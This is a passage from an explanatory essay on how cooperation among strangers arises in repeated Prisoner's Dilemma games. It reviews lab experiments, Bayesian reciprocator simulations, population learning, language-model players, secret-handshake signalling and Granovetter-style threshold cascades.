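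In a group of four with a continuation probability δ of 0.95, a player can expect to meet each of the other three about six more times. If players can recognise each other, each pair can behave like fixed partners who meet in a third of the rounds, and Camera and Casari calculate that this supports cooperation if δ is above 0.5. The ID numbers may therefore have helped mostly by letting pairs act much like fixed partners. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, players saw their current partner's record but could not recognise anyone, and cooperation did not clearly rise.

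Kamei and colleagues' estimates from older data show a similar pattern. In Camera and Casari's experiment, the estimated share of people who always defect is 20% without records, 10% with anonymous histories and 5% with ID numbers. In a 2017 experiment by Kamei with the same group size, the share is 44% without records, 16% when people see only what their partner has done to them before, and 8% when they see everyone's full history with ID numbers. Most of this fall seems to come from recognising a partner, even without knowing how that partner treated others.

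These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 5 to 17 percentage points. Some of the fall may also be an artefact of the method. The list of possible strategies had nine entries for people without records and 43 for people who saw full histories with ID numbers, so there were many more ways to classify someone who often defected. Still, the estimates suggest that some people who always defect in one setting would probably cooperate in another.

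In the punishment treatment, people could pay 5 points to take 10 from their partner after seeing the partner's move. Self-interested players would never do so, but people who had cooperated with a defector punished 58% of the time. They cooperated in 76% of their next rounds if they had punished, compared with 47% if they had not. Punishment let people respond to a defector without defecting on the next partner. But it took points from both players, and the groups achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 82% in the groups with ID numbers.

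After a partner defected, average cooperation fell and stayed low, which looks like grim trigger. But *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012) found that grim trigger describes individuals poorly and that people use many different strategies.

### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in group size, payoffs and continuation probability, and all three affect how much a defection is likely to cost the defector later. One simple measure is how often a player can expect to meet the current partner again, even without recognising them. This is δ/(1−δ) divided by the number of other players in the group:

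| Experiment | g | l | Type | δ | Group | Expected further meetings | Cooperation without records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | 1 | border | 0.90 | 14 | 0.7 | 7.5% |
| Camera and Casari, extra sessions | 1/3 | 1/3 | border | 0.95 | 14 | 1.5 | 23.6% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | 1 | border | 0.90 | 6 | 1.8 | 14.9% |
| Kamei and colleagues | 1/3 | 2/3 | defensive | 0.93 | 4 | 4.7 | 52.1% |
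| Camera and Casari | 1/3 | 1/3 | border | 0.95 | 4 | 6.3 | 59.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs, fixed partners | 1 | 1 | border | 0.90 | 2 | 9.0 | 54.9% |

Cooperation is low where people rarely meet again and above 50% where they meet often. The best evidence that group size itself matters comes from Camera and Casari's extra sessions, which kept the payoffs and the continuation probability the same but used groups of 14. Cooperation in these groups was 23.6%, compared with 55.2% in the first two games played by groups of four. The larger groups played only one game, so they had slightly less practice. Duffy and Ochs also saw more cooperation in groups of six than in groups of 14, but the difference was not statistically significant.

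Payoffs probably matter too. Duffy and Ochs's groups of six could expect slightly more future meetings than Camera and Casari's groups of 14, but they cooperated less, perhaps because their g was three times as large.

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while holding constant the main payoffs and the minimum discount factor for cooperation, which is how patient players need to be to sustain it. Cooperation still fell as the number of players rose. The players all played one joint game rather than meeting in changing pairs, so the result supports the group-size explanation only indirectly.

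The experiments also differed in the records they showed players. Duffy and Ochs showed one past round, Kamei and colleagues showed five, and Camera and Casari showed the whole game, with or without identities. None of these experiments separately varied the length of the record and players' ability to recognise partners. Researchers still disagree about the general conclusion. *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Kamei and Nesterov, 2024) starts from the premise that reputational information from an outside source "is known to improve cooperation", although Kamei led the 2021 experiment that cast doubt on this.

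Another recent experiment, *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), found that people don't always respond to what they see of others' behaviour. Its players chose in sequence and saw what the two players just before them had done. Their cooperation did not differ significantly whether both, one or neither of those two had cooperated. But they did not see a record that follows a partner from match to match, so the experiment doesn't contradict the strong response to partners' records that Kamei and colleagues observed.

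None of the games in the table with changing partners is offensive. A 2000 experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis, in which cooperation averaged 19%, is another border case, because its payoffs convert to g = l = 5/6. These experiments therefore do not test Heller and Mohlin's prediction that seeing a partner's own past moves can support cooperation in defensive games but not in offensive ones.

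## Machines that learn to cooperate with strangers

The students in these experiments decided for themselves how to interpret a partner's record. Researchers who build artificial players can specify the interpretation exactly and then see which players do well. Some players infer what kind of partner they have met, some only adjust their strategy a little after each encounter, and others are language models, which reason about the game in words. The studies also differ in how unfamiliar the partners are, since a "brief" encounter can last for thousands of rounds.

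### The Bayesian Reciprocator

The Bayesian Reciprocator is a player that cares about its partner's payoff only as far as it believes the partner is another Bayesian Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), give it this utility:

own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability that the partner is of the same type. If a choice affects several other players, each of them adds a term of this kind. The model also has Selfish players, who ignore the payoffs of others, and Altruistic players, who always value them as much as their own. All three types maximise their utility in the current game and don't plan ahead, so reciprocity can come only from changes in B.

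Suppose a player can give up 1 point so that a partner gains 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if B, the probability it assigns to its partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator, is above 1/3, because 3B is then greater than 1. It starts with B = 1/2 for everyone, so it gives to a partner it knows nothing about. If the only other types are Selfish and Altruistic, it starts by assigning each a probability of 1/4.

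After each move it sees, the player updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for occasional mistakes. If about 2.5% of moves are mistakes and Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, he will believe the following about Alice:

| What Alice has done | Bayesian Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gave | 66% | Under 1% | 33% |
| Refused to give, unprovoked | Under 5% | Over 90% | Under 3% |
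| Refused to give after Bob had refused | 66% | 33% | Under 1% |

Alice's refusal counts against her only if she had no reason to think badly of Bob. Bob therefore has to work out what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this chain by assuming that players who have seen the same events draw the same conclusions from them. Bob can then infer Alice's opinion of him by asking what an onlooker would conclude from the events he and Alice have both seen.

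This also lets two Bayesian Reciprocators recover from a mistake. If Bob refuses by accident, Alice refuses in return. But Bob still thinks she is probably a Bayesian Reciprocator, so he gives the next time. This raises her B for him back to about 50%, and she gives too. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would keep refusing each other until one made another mistake.

### Learning by watching others

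The same rule works when players never meet the same partner twice but can watch each other's encounters. Suppose Carol and Bob both saw Alice refuse someone for no reason, and Carol then sees Bob refuse Alice. A Bayesian Reciprocator would also have refused her, so Carol's B for Bob hardly falls. If Bob had given to Alice, Carol would have concluded that he was probably Altruistic.

Altruistic players and Bayesian Reciprocators behave alike towards a cooperative partner, so watching others helps players tell them apart. In a test with four Bayesian Reciprocators, three Selfish players and three Altruistic ones, the Bayesian Reciprocators identified everyone's type after seeing a few encounters. They then stopped giving to the Altruistic players as well, because B for Altruistic players is close to zero.

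This solves the problem that punishing looks like cheating, much as standing does. It also needs the kind of information that Clark and colleagues considered excessive, because Carol must know what Alice did earlier and that Bob knew about it.

In a simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a partner who is expected to cooperate lowers a player's own payoff by g and raises the partner's by 1+l. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore cooperates with such a partner only if its belief B is above g/(1+l), which is 1/2 in game A, 1/6 in game B and 2/3 in game C. With its usual starting belief of 1/2, it would be indifferent in game A, cooperate at once in game B and defect in game C. A threshold of 1/2 is also the boundary between mild and acute games in Heller and Mohlin's model.

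But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used games in which a player gives up some payoff so that someone else gains more. In such games, g and l are equal, so the simulations don't cover clearly offensive games like C.

### Evolutionary tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of ten players, starting with only the three types above. In each generation, one player copied another player's type, usually that of someone with a high payoff, or occasionally switched to a random type. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

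Each encounter used a new, randomly generated game in which one player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit one or two others. A typical option reduced the player's payoff by 1 and raised the receiver's by about 6, which corresponds to g = l = 0.2. The temptation to refuse was therefore much weaker than in A.

| Setting | When Bayesian Reciprocators did best |
|---|---|
| Fixed partners, few mistakes | Pairs played at least three games |
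| Fixed partners, nine games | Under 30% of moves were mistakes |
| New partner every game | Enough encounters were visible to everyone |
| New partner every game, everyone watching | Players misperceived fewer than 7.5% of moves |

Otherwise, Selfish players generally took over. Where Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type, average payoffs were also high. When partners changed every game, Bayesian Reciprocators could tolerate error rates above 20%, as long as enough encounters were visible.

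Misperceptions did more harm than mistaken moves. If Bob makes a mistake in public, everyone sees the same move, so their beliefs still agree. But if Carol misperceives his move, her beliefs differ from everyone else's, and she assumes that they saw what she saw. Private assessment causes the same problem in indirect reciprocity.

In another tournament, Bayesian Reciprocators played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed partners in a population of 100. The competing strategies included always defect, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Without Bayesian Reciprocators, cooperation survived only if mistakes were rare, games were long and the benefit of cooperating was large compared with its cost. The older strategies failed once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while Bayesian Reciprocators still did best at two to three times that rate. They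 were the most common type in nearly every setting that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried.

Bayesian Reciprocators tolerate mistakes because they accumulate evidence about other players. A Reciprocator that has seen a player cooperate many times will treat one defection as a probable mistake, whereas tit-for-tat defects in return regardless of the player's earlier record. Reciprocators are less forgiving early on, when they have little other evidence.

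The Bayesian Reciprocator's prior covers every type it meets in the tournaments, so they don't show how it would fare against a type it had not considered. Haggling and similar approaches try to work without assuming that the possible types are known in advance.

The Selfish players are also short-sighted. A patient player who cared only about its own payoff could cooperate in public to build a good reputation and defect when nobody could see. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but this is true only when others are watching.

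Finally, the populations are small, and players recognise everyone they see. If only some players see each encounter, a Bayesian Reciprocator may need separate beliefs for every possible group of observers. Ten players can form about a thousand such groups, and twenty can form about a million. One set of shared beliefs is enough if everyone sees everything, so players in a large population would need something like a public record.

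### Joining a population with its own conventions

A Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a list of the types it might meet, but a newcomer to an established population may have to learn the population's conventions by watching. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) ask how many encounters the newcomer needs to see.

In their model, two players meet and play the same game for a fixed number of rounds. Each has a private type that determines their payoffs. For example, an experienced surgeon may prefer to work quickly and an inexperienced one cautiously, but both do better if they work at the same pace. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call a population socially intelligent if its members have two properties:

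- **Consistency.** Whatever the partner does, a member's average payoff is at most ε below what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the partner. This shortfall is called regret.
- **Compatibility.** When two members meet, both average at least as much as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, or fall short by at most ε. Here, an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other.

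Both must hold with a probability of at least 1−δ, where δ is a small number and not the discount factor.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, consistency rules out sustained cooperation. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that defecting would have made the partner defect too. In A, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so a player's average regret equals the share of rounds in which they cooperate. If ε is 0.05, a consistent player can cooperate in at most 5% of rounds. Permanent defectors have no regret and reach the only Nash equilibrium, so they form a socially intelligent population. The theory is therefore about finding a good equilibrium that already exists in a single round, as in the stag hunt, rather than overcoming a temptation to defect.

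The newcomer sees K complete encounters between members, including the members' types, and then meets a member whose type it does not know. It aims to give this partner at least the payoff the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

If members are consistent but not compatible, even unlimited observations of them may not help a newcomer, because their behaviour may reveal nothing about what they want. In one example, the newcomer can only guess which of two games it is playing, and is wrong half the time.

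If the population's members are compatible but not consistent, they may use a secret handshake and spend the rest of the encounter punishing anyone who gets it wrong. With three actions, the newcomer may have to learn the right reply to about a thousand openings if the handshake has 11 moves, and about a million if it has 21.

Socially intelligent members can use handshakes too, so a newcomer with no observations may still fail. But a newcomer who has observed enough encounters can imitate a member for the first m rounds and then commit to a fixed way of playing. This works as follows:

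1. By imitating a member, the newcomer gets the partner to play as members do with each other, so both earn close to the payoffs of a good equilibrium.
2. The newcomer picks one of these rounds at random and notes the partner's action in it. It then looks at every round in which the partner chose that action, and adopts the mix of actions that it played itself in those rounds.
3. The partner could earn as much as in those rounds by repeating the same action. Because the partner is consistent, it will do almost that well or better.

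The newcomer therefore doesn't have to imitate a member for the whole encounter. With N actions, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues bound the error in imitating the first m rounds by

N^(2(m+1)) · m · log K / K.

With two actions, about 26,000 observed encounters guarantee an error below 5% if m = 2, and about 6.4 million do if m = 5. These are upper bounds, so fewer encounters may be enough, but the bounds rise very steeply with m. Imitating a member for 100 rounds would raise the exponent in the bound to 202.

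The newcomer's partners change, but each stays for a whole encounter. The newcomer sees how other members have dealt with each other, but not its current partner's past.

### Selfish learners who change partners

Even much simpler learners can learn to cooperate if they change partners often enough. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 players who try only to raise their own payoffs. Each player's strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

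In gradient learning, both players change their strategies slightly after each encounter, in the direction that would have raised their own payoff most against that partner. To calculate this direction exactly, a player has to know the partner's strategy. Results are similar in another version, where players instead try a small random change against the partner and keep it if it raises their payoff.

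The main simulations used the payoffs of C. With fixed partners, the average payoff fell almost to that of mutual defection, and only a few pairs learned to cooperate. When players got a random new partner before each learning step, the average payoff also fell at first, but then rose to that of full cooperation.

This is consistent with the proof that strangers without information about each other always defect in equilibrium. Each encounter here lasts 10,000 rounds on average, so a tit-for-tat player has time to reward and punish its partner. The encounter is brief only in that each player takes one small learning step before moving on.

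Cooperation falls at first because the players start with random strategies. Few of these strategies reward cooperation, so most players learn to defect, but some remain close to tit-for-tat. Two players who have both learned to defect have nobody else to learn from if they always play each other, but if partners change, they still sometimes meet a player who is close to tit-for-tat.

When a player who nearly always defects cooperates once with a tit-for-tat partner, the player loses l in that round. The partner cooperates in the next round, when the player will probably defect again and gain 1+g. For a patient player, the net gain is 1+g−l, which is 1 in A, −0.5 in B and 1.5 in C. In A and C, meeting tit-for-tat gives defectors a reason to cooperate more. As they do, players close to tit-for-tat gain by cooperating more and forgiving some defections, which spreads cooperation further.

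In B, a player doesn't gain from taking the first step towards cooperation, even against tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues found that players with fixed or changing partners didn't efficiently reach the best payoff in games like B, where the two players' payoffs add up to less when only one defects than when both do. This reverses the ranking for strangers who see samples of each other's moves, among whom cooperation could survive in B but not in C.

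The number of steps each player needs to learn to cooperate does not keep rising with the size of the population. In an infinite population with slightly simpler strategies, most players were defecting after 400 steps, cooperation was spreading after 3,000, and the average payoff was close to its maximum after 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the starting strategies. If everyone begins by always defecting, changing partners makes no difference, because no one meets a player who rewards cooperation. Changing partners may also not help when there are only a few possible partners. In a game where two players must coordinate but prefer different outcomes, players with fixed partners did better, because each pair could settle on one outcome and keep to it.

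Learners can also choose their partners. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) studies players who learn by trial and error and see the last one, five or ten actions of possible partners. A player who sees only one action and wants to exploit others can't tell an unconditional cooperator from someone who will retaliate. Knowing who the partner is matters less when histories are longer. Players choose partners who mostly cooperate over those who exploit others. They can then punish exploiters without defecting themselves, as with the option to exit in Clark and colleagues' model.

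### Treating opponents differently

Players can also treat strangers differently without knowing their histories. In Morozov and Feigel's *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a player's willingness to cooperate depends on the opponent, for example on the opponent's appearance. Populations can evolve high levels of cooperation this way without family ties, spatial structure or explicit rules of reciprocity, but players must recognise opponents consistently over multiple encounters.

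Morozov described the model in an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). The payoffs he gives are those of A multiplied by ten. If each player has a single probability of cooperating with everyone, simulated populations collapse into defection within about 500 generations. In the new model, players recognise which group an opponent belongs to and can cooperate with some groups but not others.

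Suppose everyone in A cooperates and earns 1. If a small new group defects on everyone else, but everyone else cooperates with its members, they each earn about 2 and the group spreads. Once it has taken over, its members mostly meet each other, so they each earn 1 if they cooperate among themselves and nothing if they defect. Morozov says the model breaks down when such a group takes over and its members defect on each other.

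Recognition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) describes two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One switched to nearly full cooperation and stayed there although selfish mutants kept appearing, while the other collapsed into defection. Steigman calls cooperative communities "remarkably resilient", but Morozov told Nautilus that a new mutant eventually outcompetes even a cooperative group, and another group takes over after a chaotic transition.

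Mimics ended cooperation in Levine and Pesendorfer's similar model, but Morozov leaves such deception to future research. The players may also meet more than once, so they are not necessarily strangers. According to Rutgers, Morozov's university, the simulations included populations of neural networks playing repeated games, and Morozov sums up the requirement as remembering past opponents and reacting to them in the same way.

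### Language models as players

Researchers have also tested language models, which can read a description of the game and a partner's record without training on that game. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether groups of these models could develop norms of indirect reciprocity over many generations. They used the Donor Game, which biologists often use to study image scoring. In this game, one player decides whether to help another who cannot return the favour directly.

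Some theory exists for play with fixed partners. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* models a language model as a player that draws one hypothesis about its opponents at random, with probability equal to its belief in that hypothesis, and then replies optimally to it. Unlike a haggling learner, this player doesn't favour the hypotheses under which it would earn the most. The convergence theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and enough evidence to tell them apart. A model that meets a new partner every round gets very little evidence about each one, unless it also sees a record of that partner's past play.

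*CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, including repeated play with the same partners and records of what others have done. Records were significantly less effective than repeated play. Adding higher-order information, which puts a partner's past actions in context, made cooperation slightly worse, although in theory it should help. The models may have had trouble using this information, or its wording may have been confusing.

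The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history yet, which weakens the incentive to build a good record. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies was also unusually common when the models saw records, at 58%. Contracts worked better in at least one respect, because a single well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the models to cooperate.

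In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people and language models played with either fixed or shuffled partners. The models included Qwen, Gemma, Falcon, Llama and Phi. Cooperation rates across all rounds included:

| Player | Fixed partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
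| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, as we would expect if they cooperate partly to secure a partner's cooperation later. Most of the models did not respond this way. Gemma's cooperation rate fell by 5 percentage points, the largest drop of any model. Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time in both settings, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when their partners changed.

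High cooperation among these models doesn't show that they have solved the problem of cooperating with strangers. Qwen always cooperates, which works well with other cooperators but offers no protection against a defector. If more successful strategies spread, a population that always cooperated would soon fill with defectors.

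## Hypotheses about what share of the population cooperates

The 2024 haggling essay ends with an unsolved problem about learners who meet a new partner every round. Before each choice, they see the partner's internal state, including everything the partner has experienced. Because their partners change, they can't lock in cooperation as a fixed pair can, so reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome seems to require a new idea. The essay tentatively suggests hypotheses that "postulate progressively higher portions of the population to be cooperative".

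Nobody appears to have published a theorem or an algorithm based on this proposal, or a precise definition of the hypotheses. The definition below illustrates what they might look like, and the numbers that follow are calculated from it and are not established results.

### What a hypothesis about the share is worth

Let hₚ be the hypothesis that at least a share p of the population cooperates with anyone whose history qualifies. It doesn't restrict how the rest of the population behaves, or how anyone treats a player whose history doesn't qualify. When p = 0 it restricts nothing, so it is the same as the hypothesis ⊤, which no observation can falsify.

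A history might qualify if the player has never defected on a partner whose own history qualified at the time. This definition is recursive, but each step goes back at least one round, and everyone's empty history in the first round qualifies. Players can check the whole chain because a full history includes what the player saw of past partners' histories. Haggling also requires that a learner can recover from a mistake, so we assume that a player who breaks the rule qualifies again after T rounds.

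The value of hₚ depends on what Alice can tell about her partners. Suppose she can see from a partner's history whether he will cooperate with her, and that defecting on those who won't does not harm her own standing. Then she gets 1 from each cooperator and at least 0 from everyone else, so she can secure an average of p. Permanent defection secures nothing, because hₚ doesn't specify how others treat a defector. So for any p above zero, cooperating with cooperators is better than permanent defection, as long as Alice is patient and T is long enough. If she defects on a cooperator, she gains g once and loses p on average in each of the next T rounds, so T must be more than g/p. In A, T must be more than 2 rounds if half the population cooperates, and more than 100 if 1% does.

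Now suppose that Alice can't tell cooperators from other players. To keep her standing, she has to cooperate with everyone, and up to 1−p of her partners may defect on her. She can then secure only

p − (1−p)l.

The same formula applies if she can recognise defectors but would damage her own record by defecting on them, as when punishment looks like cheating. Cooperating is then better than defecting only if p is above l/(1+l), which also limited the share of good records under GrimK.

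| Cooperative share p | Value if cooperators are recognisable | A, if not | B, if not | C, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Share needed to beat defection | Any above 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A negative number means Alice would do better to defect, which gives her at least 0. Without recognition, B requires the largest share of cooperators, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses the most in B. The temptation g doesn't affect the value.

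Recognition may also be imperfect. If a share m of the population looks cooperative but defects, Alice can secure p − ml by cooperating with everyone who looks cooperative. If 5% of the population are real cooperators, this is positive as long as m is below 5% in A, 2.5% in B and 10% in C. Alice therefore still needs a cooperator share of l/(1+l), but now only among the players who look cooperative.

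A guarantee of this kind doesn't make cooperation stable. If nobody can recognise defectors, cooperators have to cooperate with them too. The hypothesis that a share p cooperates whatever Alice does is then also true, and it is worth p(1+g), more than hₚ guarantees. A learner with that hypothesis on its list would defect. Recognising defectors therefore both protects cooperators and gives them a reason to keep cooperating.

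### Searching downwards or upwards

A haggling learner always acts on one of the most valuable hypotheses that the evidence still allows. The value of hₚ rises with p, so the learner starts with p = 1 and moves down as it rejects the higher shares. This works well for a single learner in a population whose cooperative share never changes, because the learner comes down to roughly the true share and can then secure the corresponding value.

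But "progressively higher" suggests a search in the other direction, and the haggling algorithm can't move up. If Alice is acting on the hypothesis that at least 50% cooperate and finds that 70% do, her hypothesis is still true, so she keeps it. If she rejected higher shares when few people cooperated, she won't reconsider them when more people do.

Hypotheses in which the share of cooperators grows could avoid this problem. Suppose that, under one such hypothesis, 10% of the population cooperates at first and 90% from round 500 onwards, and that cooperators are recognisable. Its value is only 0.11 at δ = 0.99, because rounds from 500 onwards then carry little weight, but 0.86 at δ = 0.9999. A very patient learner would therefore choose it early on, and a low share of cooperators in the first 500 rounds would not refute it.

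This creates two new difficulties. A hypothesis that depends on the round number is not resettable, since the learner can't return to round 1. The proof of haggling's guarantee for a single learner requires resettable hypotheses. The learner could also move from a hypothesis that predicts growth by round 500 to one that predicts it by round 5,000, and then by round 50,000. It loses little by waiting if cooperators are recognisable. If they aren't, a learner in A who cooperates with everyone while only 10% cooperate loses 0.8 per round.

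Rejecting a hypothesis about the share also takes many rounds. In the simple version of haggling, one unexpected move falsifies a hypothesis, but no single move can refute the claim that 60% of the population cooperates. Suppose the true share is 50%. After 100 rounds, the share Alice has observed will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, so 60% is two standard errors away and she can reject it with reasonable confidence. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 10,000 rounds.

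A learner who rejects a hypothesis at two standard errors would wrongly reject a true one about 2% of the time. In a population of a million, more than 20,000 learners would make this mistake on a single test. If learners kept testing at the same standard, nearly all of them would eventually reject the truth, so they would have to require stronger evidence over time.

Access to histories could help players learn much faster what share of the population cooperates. If Alice meets a partner who has played 100 rounds, she can see 100 earlier encounters, and may learn as much from that one meeting as from playing 100 rounds herself. But the share may have changed since those encounters.

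Cooperation withstands experimentation better in a large population than in a fixed pair. A haggling learner that occasionally tries for a higher payoff can falsify its fixed partner's hypothesis and end their cooperation. In a large population, one player's experiment has no visible effect on the share that cooperates. Even if everyone experiments in 1% of rounds, that share only falls to 99%.

### When everyone is learning

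The hardest problem is that the share depends on what the other learners believe. Without recognition, everyone cooperates if they all believe that the share is above l/(1+l), and everyone defects if they all believe that it is lower, so either belief is self-fulfilling.

The result can therefore depend on timing. Suppose learners have the hypotheses hₚ and one that is more ambitious, namely that everyone cooperates whatever they do. They all start by defecting, expecting to get 1+g each round. Because some learners demand less evidence than others, 40% of them reject this hypothesis early and turn to hₚ, while the other 60% do so only much later. Nobody can recognise cooperators:

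| Example | Share needed | Early learners find | Late learners find | Final cooperative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40%, and give up | 60%, and continue | 60% |
| B | 67% | 40%, and give up | 60%, and give up | 0 |
| C | 33% | 40%, and continue | 100%, and continue | 100% |

In A, the early learners never return to cooperation, although the share of cooperators eventually rises above the level they needed. They have no reason to regret this, because they exploit the late learners and get 1.2 per round, while the late learners get 0.2. If cooperators were recognisable, the early learners would have continued cooperating in all three games, because 40% is well above zero.

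Learners must also agree on which histories qualify a player for cooperation, or they will refuse to cooperate with each other, like programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The haggling essay argues that learners who give simpler hypotheses more weight are more likely to settle on simple outcomes. Similarly, when people win a prize only if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order, most choose ABC. This tendency might lead learners to a common rule, but nobody has shown that it would.

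### Secret handshakes

If cooperators can recognise each other, even a small group can do better than the defectors around it. *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1989) studies mutants who send a costless signal and look for it in others. In a population of defectors, they cooperate with each other and defect on anyone who doesn't signal. If they make up a share s of the population, they earn s per round, while ordinary defectors earn nothing. This "secret handshake" gives them the same payoff that hₚ guarantees when cooperators are recognisable.

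But the signal doesn't reveal what its sender will do. An imitator who signals and then defects earns s(1+g), which in A is twice what an honest signaller earns. Robson concluded that a population playing a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently. In the repeated game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the same argument seemed to show that cooperation must eventually evolve.

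In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found that once the imitators have made a handshake worthless, a new group with a different handshake can arise, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods, particularly when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection and the gain from defecting alone was small. In some cases, however, a larger gain from defecting alone led to more cooperation. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) ask when costly signals of this kind can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two related games.

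A visible history could serve as a handshake that is harder to fake, but it isn't free. A cooperator who has met only defectors, and has defected on all of them, has a history just like a defector's. To stand out, this player has to do something that a defector wouldn't, such as cooperating in the first round of life. Among defectors this costs l once. If a share s of the population already recognises this sign, the player then earns s per round, so the cost is worth paying if

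s > l(1−δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.99, the group must make up about 1% of the population in A, 2% in B and 0.5% in C. Smaller groups do worse than the defectors. This fits an early result by Heller and Mohlin (2015), who found that defection is evolutionarily stable however much players can observe, since evolutionary stability only requires resisting small enough groups. But the share the group needs shrinks towards zero as players become more patient.

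Histories also limit what an imitator can gain. A signaller with no visible past can cheat in every round, but a player with a visible history can cheat only once before everyone knows. Suppose that in A, with δ = 0.99, honest members make up 5% of the population, imitators are rare, and anyone who cheats a member loses their standing for life. The expected lifetime payoffs are then:

| Strategy | Costless signal, no visible history | Visible history |
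|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Join and cooperate with members | 5.0 | 3.95 |
| Join and cheat members | 10.0 | 0.66 |

When histories are visible, imitators do better than ordinary defectors but much worse than honest members. This depends on the history being complete and permanent, because players who could erase entries or start again under a new name could cheat repeatedly.

Some defections may never appear in a player's history. Jonathan Goodman, a researcher on human evolution at Cambridge, modelled covert mimics, some of whom defect without detection. He warns that cooperation in such models may last only because free riders don't get an opportunity to defect. If so, a player with a long history of cooperation might simply never have had a good chance to cheat.

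### How a small share could grow

If the first few cooperators do well enough to persist, others might join them one by one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) analysed such decisions, whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have made the same choice. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people in a square might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only one person riots,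 because nobody is willing to be the second.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) has joined by step t, then

r(t+1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when F(r) = r.

For cooperators who can't recognise each other, the threshold is l/(1+l). In A, everyone has a threshold of 50%, so no cascade can start from a small share. A cascade requires players with different thresholds, for instance because some have more to lose. Thresholds of 0, 50% and 90% correspond to l = 0, 1 and 9. The players who start a cascade lose nothing, or nearly nothing, when a partner defects on them.

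Small differences in the spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average threshold. If thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the process stops when about 4% have joined. With a standard deviation of 13 points, nearly everyone joins.

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them make occasional mistakes and act a little before or after they reach their threshold. They simulated groups of 100 close to the point where the outcome changes. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of about 3%, all the groups reached full participation within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. Mistakes can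 also start a cascade in a group where nobody has a threshold of 0.

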